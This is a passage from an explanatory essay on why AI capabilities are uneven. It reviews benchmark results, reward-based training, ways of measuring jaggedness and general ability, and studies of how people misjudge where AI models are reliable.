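| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |

DeepSeek R1 relied heavily on familiar names, and GPT-5 less so. Gemini's improvement on Blocksworld is odd, since gibberish names should not make a problem easier. Gemini reasoned at much greater length on the disguised problems, so it may have worked more carefully when the names gave no clues. The improvement may also be partly luck. Gemini solved more disguised problems than normal ones in four of the eight types and fewer in the other four, so the Blocksworld result alone is weak evidence that it didn't need the names.

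The experiment supports a moderate version of the data explanation. Familiar wording helps, but the models also solved many new problems without it, and some of their correct plans had more than 500 steps. Corrêa and colleagues did not test people, who would surely find the gibberish harder too.

### Rewards that a computer can check

After learning from text, many models go through a further stage of training with verifiable rewards, meaning that an automatic check tells the model whether its answer is correct. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used version of this training, then compares each attempt with the others:

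advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training software adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With a success rate of 1%, the chance is 8%, and with a rate of one in 10,000, it is below 0.1%. The method therefore works best on problems that a model can already solve occasionally.

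*Minerva* (2026), which applies this training to reports on cyberattacks, describes a workaround. When every attempt fails, the software shows the model the correct answer and has it write a short justification. It then trains the model to produce that justification from the original question alone. This requires someone to know the answer already, so it would not help with an open problem.

*DyJR* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, describes verifiable rewards as central to improving reasoning in fields with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding. A computer can easily run a program against tests or compare a number with the correct one. No comparable check exists for whether a legal brief is persuasive.

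DeepSeek R1, one of the models that established this kind of training, fits this explanation. It did much better on short-answer olympiad problems than on basic proofs, which a simple answer check can't grade. Lean has since made proofs checkable too, and AI systems then proved major theorems in 2026.

But an automatic check is not enough by itself. Every clock picture has one correct answer, and the household tasks in the BEHAVIOR Challenge have formal goals that software can test, yet AI did badly at both in 2025. Companies may not have trained their models on clocks. Most of the 2025 robot programs almost never completed a task, so they would have had few successes to learn from. Long tasks may make this worse. *DyJR* notes that standard training of this kind is often inefficient and unstable when the chain of reasoning is long.

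### Practice that differs from the real task

Even a reliable checker can test the wrong thing. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI improves fastest where practice closely resembles the real task.

The idea comes from robotics, where the difference between simulation and reality is called the sim-to-real gap. In 2025, the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The physical robot then walked without further changes. Teaching a robot to hammer a nail this way is much harder because success depends on the forces and friction between hand and hammer. If the simulator gets these slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that works only in simulation. Because "the floor doesn't do anything", as the robotics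 executive Brian Machado put it, walking mostly avoids this problem.

Lee argues that the gap between training and real work is tiny for code and mathematics. A program runs by the same precise rules in both, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that Lean accepts. Board games are similar. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself. This also shows that a system doesn't need human examples when it can practice on the real task. Lawyers and salespeople, by contrast, deal with other people, and nobody knows how to simulate people well.

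Some results in earlier sections fit this argument. Agents did much worse on live websites than on copies of websites, though the tests were different. Training on photographs of clocks improved a model's reading of real clocks about twice as much as training on artificial clocks did. Hong's trial of models on Epoch AI's own work is also consistent with it.

However, the AI Index's 12% figure for household tasks does not support Lee's argument, because the training demonstrations came from the same simulator as the test. The sim-to-real gap can't explain that figure, though it may well hold back physical robots.

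The evidence from the professions is also thin. Lee observes that AI does not seem close to transforming law or architecture the way it is transforming programming. That could be because models are bad at the work, but it could also be because firms change slowly or someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

### A limited training budget

Developers also decide which abilities to work on. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this into a mathematical theory. Each step of training changes a model slightly, and the change improves some abilities more than others. They define jaggedness by how unevenly abilities have improved by the end:

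J = (1/m) × Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)²

Here m is the number of abilities, Gᵢ is the improvement in ability i, and Ḡ is the average improvement. If three abilities each improve by 10 points, J is 0. If they improve by 25, 5 and 0 points, the average is still 10 but J is about 117.

Unlike the definition used by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, this one doesn't compare models with people. Doubling every improvement quadruples J, so a model counts as more jagged when its improvements are larger but in the same proportions.

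The trade-off result starts from a fixed training budget B, which is roughly the total size of all the changes to the model. Ability i receives a share Wᵢ of it, and the shares add up to B. Shu and Wei assume that each unit of the budget improves an ability by at least α points and at most β. Apart from small errors, this gives:

Gᵢ ≥ α × Wᵢ

If developers spend more of a fixed budget on one ability, less is left for the others, and the improvement that the theory guarantees for them must fall on average. Their actual improvement does not have to fall, because Shu and Wei allow for abilities that share some underlying structure, so that training on one also improves another. For example, practice at writing code might help with mathematics.

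They go further in their main theorem, claiming that a sufficiently uneven budget must produce uneven improvement. The proof doesn't establish this, because a minimum for each ability doesn't guarantee that the improvements will differ. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2, and that one ability gets one unit of the budget while another gets two. If the first gains 2 points per unit and the second gains 1, perhaps because training was more effective at the stage when the model practiced the first, both improve by 2 points and J is zero. The theorem would hold if a unit of the budget always produced the same improvement.

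The theory makes predictions that a developer could test. It predicts that the way training effort concentrates early on will forecast later unevenness better than model size does. It also predicts that making a model larger without broadening its training goals will leave it uneven. Shu and Wei propose these tests but do not run them.

Mathur and colleagues' results resemble the second prediction. They asked 30 model versions for as many distinct ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Weak models ran out of ideas quickly on almost every question. Stronger models ran out quickly on some but produced long lists on others, so their results varied more. But the test has no maximum score, and the spread would also have grown if stronger models had improved by the same proportion on every question.

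Abilities seem to overlap considerably in recent models. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the hardest level of FrontierMath, completed almost all of a set of office tasks and outranked 40 specialized robot-control models. These results don't contradict the theorem, because Astra's developers may have had a larger budget than before, but they suggest that improving a model in one area need not make it worse in another.

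### Mental processes that leave little trace

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that models' abilities are uneven because they learn from finished work, such as essays, and not from the thinking behind it. An essay does not show which drafts the writer rejected or how the writer noticed a mistake. The paper uses "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone. Its examples include monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy, continual learning and understanding other people.

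In one example, several leading models from late 2025 were asked to build a web application for practicing three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but usually included impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude Code had loaded chess software that could have caught this error but did not use it to check the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would at least have checked that the puzzles worked.

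Mineault and colleagues also look at how success falls as tasks get longer, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. If a model is equally likely to fail at every moment, its chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. It then succeeds on 80% of tasks of length 0.223/λ and 50% of tasks of length 0.693/λ. The first length is 0.32 times the second.

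GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3. The ratio has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and it is 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the chance of failing declines more as a task goes on. If success follows a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure times, a person or model with a ratio of 0.32 would complete 0.1% of tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time. With a ratio of 0.2 they would complete 3%, and with the human ratio 21%.

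The length of tasks that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Mythos, but the ratio barely changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer errors per step but still recover from them less well than people do.

The ratios are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a low ratio, even if nobody corrected a mistake, because the chance of failing seems to decline once the hardest cases have dropped out. A mixture of more and less capable people has the same effect, so some of the difference between people and models could come from greater variation among the people.

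As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. They point out that the large existing brain datasets mostly concern vision and language, which models already do well. Those datasets can't explain why models are good at language, though, since companies trained them mainly on text and images. Mineault and colleagues also count visual perception among the abilities that AI has largely mastered, which is hard to reconcile with models' trouble reading clocks.

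### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests several of these supposedly missing abilities directly. Its 135 original games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting, then apply what it has learned to later levels. Scores compare the number of actions a player needs with the number people needed, so a score of 10% does not mean a model finished 10% of the games.

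In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, examined 160 records of play to find out why they scored so low. The models often noticed what a button did but could not work out how that fitted into the game. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 wasted its moves in a game about key combinations because it treated the game as Breakout. In another game, Claude cleared the first level despite having a wrong theory of what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept that theory.

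The mistaken identities are good evidence for the data explanation, because the models applied common patterns from their training where they didn't belong. But the test software was part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

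ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores since then. The table compares these with scores from the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the contest's December results.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
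| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The models themselves also improved, since GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public ones.

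These results are a problem for the strongest version of the dark matter argument. Exploring, revising a wrong theory and learning within a task all seemed beyond models in spring, but by September a model could do them in these games. OpenAI probably did not need brain recordings for that.

The results don't show how the models learned to play the games. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so a company could build similar ones and train a model on them with verifiable rewards. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

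Smaller models remain very uneven. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec observed that reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement, and he explained the difference by evolution. Natural selection has refined the brain systems for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years. People use these systems without effort or awareness, so they underestimate how much work is involved. Abstract reasoning is more recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it, so a machine needs less skill to match them.

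This predicts that the older a skill is, the harder it should be to build into a machine, and the overall contrast between mathematics and housework fits. Unlike the training explanations, this one also explains why AI's failures surprise people so much. People can't remember learning to pick up a cup, so they have no sense of how hard it is.

The evolutionary explanation fits the details less well. Animals walked long before anyone used a hammer, but robots learn to walk more easily than they learn to hammer. Recognizing faces and understanding speech are also old skills, and computers became good at both years before an AI system won gold at the mathematics olympiad. Reading a clock depends on the old ability to judge angles, but clocks are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to read them.

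The paradox is also no guide to what would close the gap. Moravec was writing about how much computation perception requires, and computers have since become far more powerful. Most of today's disagreements are about data and training, and how long ago a skill evolved has little bearing on either.

### Which explanations fit clocks, computer tasks and robots

For clocks, the best explanation is a combination of training data and training effort. Models improved when researchers trained them on more varied clocks, and similar models from leading companies had very different scores. The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes, because training a model on thousands of new clock pictures gives it both new data and more practice. Difficulty describing how people read clocks seems unlikely to be the main problem, since the steps are easy to write down.

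Scores on short computer tasks rose quickly, which fits the explanations based on verifiable rewards and realistic practice. A script can check an agent's work, and the agent can practice with real programs.

Results on long computer tasks are harder to interpret. Agents make little effort to find and correct their own mistakes, which may mean that they lack the self-monitoring that Mineault and colleagues describe. But a model that rarely completes a long task gets few rewards to learn from, which could produce the same behavior. Researchers could test this by rewarding agents for reaching intermediate goals. If the agents then began to check their work without any data on how people think, the dark matter explanation would be unnecessary for these tasks.

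In simulated housework, the likely causes of robots' low scores are that they have too few varied demonstrations, especially of recovery from mistakes, and too few complete successes to learn from. Physical robots also face the sim-to-real gap. Moravec's paradox predicts that robots will lag behind, but so do all these other explanations, so the low scores are only weak evidence for the paradox in particular.

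Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a model is weak at a skill from a lack of data or a lack of effort, because the leading companies disclose little about what they train their models on. Researchers could test this on an open model by training several copies with the same total computation. They would give some copies more varied examples of the weak skill and others more practice on the examples they already had.

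## Measuring unevenness, and whether one general ability lies behind it

The AI Index's headline pairs one company's olympiad medal with another company's clock-reading score, but its charts also show wide gaps within individual models. One number for jaggedness can summarize these gaps, though it depends heavily on which tests are included. Models tend to rank in a similar order across tests, which some researchers take as a sign of a single general ability.

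### Three models on four tests

The table compares three leading models of early 2026, using scores from the Index's charts. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions on academic subjects, each with ten options. MMMU has college-level questions that come with images. In ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

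| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 91.2% | 89.1% | 87.4% | None given |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 83.9% | 86.7% | 88.6% (best expert) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 69.2% | 43.3% | 62% (general public) |
| ClockBench | 32.2% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 90.7% |

Stanford HAI gives no human score for ARC-AGI-2, so the 62% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test. Its 407 participants worked in 90-minute sessions, earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, and solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted. This is a rough baseline because the final test left out many of those puzzles.

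Claude Opus 4.6 shows the sharpest contrast. In March 2026 it led the Arena leaderboard with a rating of 1,503. It came last of the fifteen models in the clock chart. (The charts don't always state how long a model could reason, so a row may compare different settings.)

### A simple measure of jaggedness

One way to measure jaggedness is the standard deviation of the gaps between a model's scores and people's:

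dᵢ = model's score on test i − human score on test i

jaggedness = √[(1/n) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²]

Here n is the number of tests and d̄ is the average gap. A model that beat people by 10 points on every test would have a jaggedness of 0, which fits Morris and colleagues' definition of a smooth model.

Three of the tests above have a human score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gaps on them are −0.4 points on MMMU, +15.1 on ARC-AGI-2 and −58.5 on ClockBench. The average gap is −14.6 points and the jaggedness is 32 points. The next table shows the same calculation for all three models, and then the results of changing one thing at a time.

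| Calculation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, ARC-AGI-2 and ClockBench | 32 | 39 | 32 |
| Without ClockBench | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| With a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 | 24 | 32 | 31 |

Most of the jaggedness comes from the clock test. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 goes from the most jagged of the three models to the least. Adding a test can have a much smaller effect. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro's GPQA Diamond score, which was 13 points above the experts', lowers the model's jaggedness only from 32 to 30.

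The human baseline also affects how uneven a model looks. The last row uses 100% for ARC-AGI-2 because at least two people solved each puzzle in the final test, so a group could in principle solve them all. This makes Gemini 3.1 Pro look considerably less uneven but barely affects GPT-5.2.

The measure also doesn't show how good a model is. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four tests but is just as jagged.

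Some of any spread in scores is noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models and warned that it is often unclear whether a difference in rank reflects ability or how the test was run. But noise can't explain the clock gap, because the standard error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's clock score is only about 3.5 points.

### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

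In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

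Epoch AI points out that these correlations partly reflect progress over time. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on different tests correlate even if the tests measure different things. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

Another way to look for a general ability is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one ability lay behind all the scores, this sum, called the first component, would account for nearly all the variation. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. He found 90% for 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found 66%.

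Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92% to 64% when models that reason at length arrived in late 2024, and suggests that models were becoming more specialized. The later figure rests on only four models and four benchmarks. In a sample that small, the first component would be about 60% by chance even if the tests were unrelated, so the drop is very weak evidence of specialization. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are small.

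The result also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three underlying abilities and another found only one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and reports that the first component accounts for about half the variation. The second component was statistically borderline. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6's poor clock score fits this pattern, although the analysis predates that model.

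Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. Models may have a single deep ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

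### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever the reason, the agreement between benchmarks is strong enough for Epoch AI to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have been run on all of them, but many have been run on several, and these overlaps link the benchmarks. If one model is run on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B help show how hard A is compared with C.

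Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models of similar ability, but saturates sooner.

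Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores, not release dates or the computing power behind each model. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the ends of a test are weak evidence of ability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else relative to them.

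The ECI leaves out Arena and similar leaderboards, since the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A specialized model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which would make the ECI too high.

The ECI can also reveal unevenness, because Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. But this compares models only with one another. If every model were bad at reading clocks, the calculation would rate a clock benchmark as highly difficult, and no model would look weak at it relative to its ECI.

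### Profiles instead of a single score

Other researchers start from what is known about human abilities and score AI on each. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They take ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and give each a maximum score of 10%.

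| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, but its profile is slightly more uneven, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points instead of 2.7. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could keep new information from one conversation to the next, such as what the user had discussed the day before.

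Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, because a model with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory. They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. The 10% cap means the profile shows where a model falls short of an educated adult but not how far ahead it is elsewhere. The profile excludes physical skills, so it would not show trouble with housework. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, which are poor guides to current ones.

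Google DeepMind's framework handles the comparison with people more carefully. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten abilities, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They propose giving the same private tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. A system's score for each ability would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

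This would avoid comparing a model with the best expert on one test and with the general public on another. But Burnell and colleagues have not applied the framework to any real model, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say good tests are scarce for several of the abilities, including attention and learning.

An August 2026 report by Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled six real models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers gave the models 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models had rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded various abilities, which the researchers grouped into eight. The researchers then estimated the level of demand at which each model began to fail. That level is more informative than the percentage of questions a model answered correctly,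 just as knowing how high an athlete can jump is more useful than knowing how often they cleared the bar.

All six profiles were similar. The models were generally strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest on planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and combining information rather than for knowing more.

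The shared shape is weaker evidence of jaggedness than it seems, because each ability has its own rating scale. A demand of 4 on language is not necessarily as hard as a demand of 4 on keeping track of objects, so part of the shape may come from the scales. The raw scores varied less, from 46% on questions involving keeping track of objects to 65% on those involving social understanding. Prunty and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and most questions were text only.

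They also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their work and combined the answers with the models' profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 kinds of work activity, and the order of the other models changed little, so in this study, too, models with uneven profiles fell into roughly one ranking.

### Does jaggedness come from the choice of tests?

A skeptic could argue that AI looks jagged only because researchers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be such tasks, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was included only after at least two people had solved it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them.

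The history of these puzzles gives the argument some support. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the original 2019 test and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. As models improved, the designers had to use puzzles that were harder for people too. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the 62% scored by members of the public. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that in July GPT-5.6 passed 90% on both tests but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. Someone who looks only at the newest test will therefore always see a large gap.

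If a model had the same strengths and weaknesses as people, a researcher who looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI would find almost none. ClockBench and the ARC-AGI tests therefore show that models were uneven when tested. They can't show how common such gaps are across everything people do, because researchers chose the tasks to expose them.

Estimating that would require tasks chosen for other reasons. The ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* come close, because psychologists had identified them in people long before language models existed, and GPT-5's scores on them still ranged from 0 to the maximum. The test is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues already knew what AI was bad at when they chose the specific tasks and weights. The household activities in the BEHAVIOR Challenge came from surveys of what people wanted robots to do, but they don't measure performance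 on tasks outside the home.

### How models can share a weak spot and still fit one scale

The evidence for a general ability is compatible with the evidence for jaggedness. A general ability is inferred from correlations between test scores, which measure whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. These correlations don't depend on the average score on each test, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

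For example, eight models appear in both the Index's MMMU chart and its ClockBench chart, and the correlation between their two sets of scores is 0.74. (It is 0.55 if only the models' rank order counts, and eight models are too few for a precise estimate.) All eight were within 9 points of the best human expert on MMMU but at least 58 points below people on ClockBench. A researcher who saw only the correlation would miss this difference and might conclude that both tests measure much the same ability.

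A single scale therefore works fairly well for comparing models with one another, but not for comparing models with people. Under the ECI formula, whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. People would need an ECI both higher and lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because they beat it on clocks by 58 points, while skilled non-experts are far behind it on GPQA's science questions.

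## What uneven ability means for users and forecasters

A single scale can help someone choose between models, but it can't help them decide which tasks to hand over. The 2023 study of consultants that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" found that people who misjudge this can do worse with AI than without it.

### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues split their 758 consultants roughly in half. One half worked on tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well, and the other on a task they chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

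The first half had to develop a new shoe for a neglected group of customers. The job had 18 parts, such as suggesting ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. According to the 2023 working paper, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked 25.1% faster and received quality ratings more than 40% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier exercise improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those who had scored above average.

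The second half advised a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet alone was misleading, so they had to combine it with details from the interviews to reach the right answer.

| Condition | Chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts | 60% |

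With about 125 people in each group, the gap between consultants with and without AI is too large to be due to chance. The 10-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that a short lesson helped people notice when GPT-4 was wrong. A manager might also have missed the errors, because graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly even when the recommended brand was wrong.

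The researchers picked a single task they knew GPT-4 would struggle with, so the experiment can't show how often AI causes this kind of harm. A current model might well choose the right brand. The more lasting result is that skilled people relied on a model where it was unreliable, even though the problem was typical of their own profession.

### Whether people can find the boundary

Later evidence suggests that people do have consistent expectations about where a model will succeed, but that these expectations can be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people judging from one of a model's answers whether it would get another question right. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions where people would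 choose to rely on them. Seeing a model answer hard questions well can lead people to trust it on other questions that it may get wrong.

After finishing a task, people can also misjudge whether AI helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is a poor guide to late 2026. The mistaken belief is more worrying, because people who can't tell that a tool slowed them down are unlikely to learn when not to use it.

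### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of missing information. Users may know how good a model is on average, from benchmarks or its reputation, but they don't know how reliable it is on their particular task. The paper shows mathematically how a good average can mislead them.

It places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers in between. The right answer can change unpredictably from one task to the next, so the estimates get worse further from a known point. For a task at position x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is:

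error = (x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

In a gap of length 1, the error is 0.09 a tenth of the way across and 0.25 in the middle. The average error across a gap is one sixth of the gap's length, so longer gaps have larger average errors. They also contain more tasks.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of 2-metre and 8-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers anything above 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the simple average is below that limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

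In the full model the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of the line. The average gap is 1/λ, but the average task sits in a gap of length 2/λ. This doubles the average error, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). Gans then gives each use of the AI a payoff:

payoff = 1 − error ÷ q

Not using the AI has a payoff of 0, so q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. q is small when mistakes do serious harm or are hard to check. The main result is that a user who can't see where the gaps are should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

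Suppose that λ is 1 and q is 0.25. Putting these numbers into Gans's formulas gives:

| How the payoff is worked out | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|
| From the length of the average gap | +0.33 |
| From using the AI on every task | −0.33 |
| From using the AI only where its error is below q | +0.26 |

A person who relied on the AI for everything would be worse off than without it, even though the first row makes it look worthwhile. A person who could see its error in advance would use it for about half of their tasks and come out ahead. On these assumptions, an accurate signal of when to trust the AI would make it useful instead of harmful, without any improvement in the AI itself. Doubling the number of known points would raise the payoff from using the AI on every task to +0.33.

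How much a real benchmark would mislead a user depends on its questions. If the test sampled the same tasks that the user faces, its average would already include the long gaps. It would mislead the user if it drew too heavily on subjects that training data cover well, as exams may do. But people's everyday requests probably also cluster around common, well-covered topics, in which case users would meet fewer gaps than in the model.

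Gans also concludes that larger models remain just as jagged, because adding known points shrinks all the gaps in proportion. On the bridge, spans of 2 and 8 metres become 1 and 4, and a walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. This conclusion assumes that new knowledge is added at random. But developers can make the profile smoother by targeting gaps that someone has found, as some probably did with analog clocks.

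The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how large these effects are in practice, but it gives a reason to expect users to learn slowly. When tasks differ in many ways, success on one reveals little about the next, so even a careful user needs a lot of experience to find out where a model works.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

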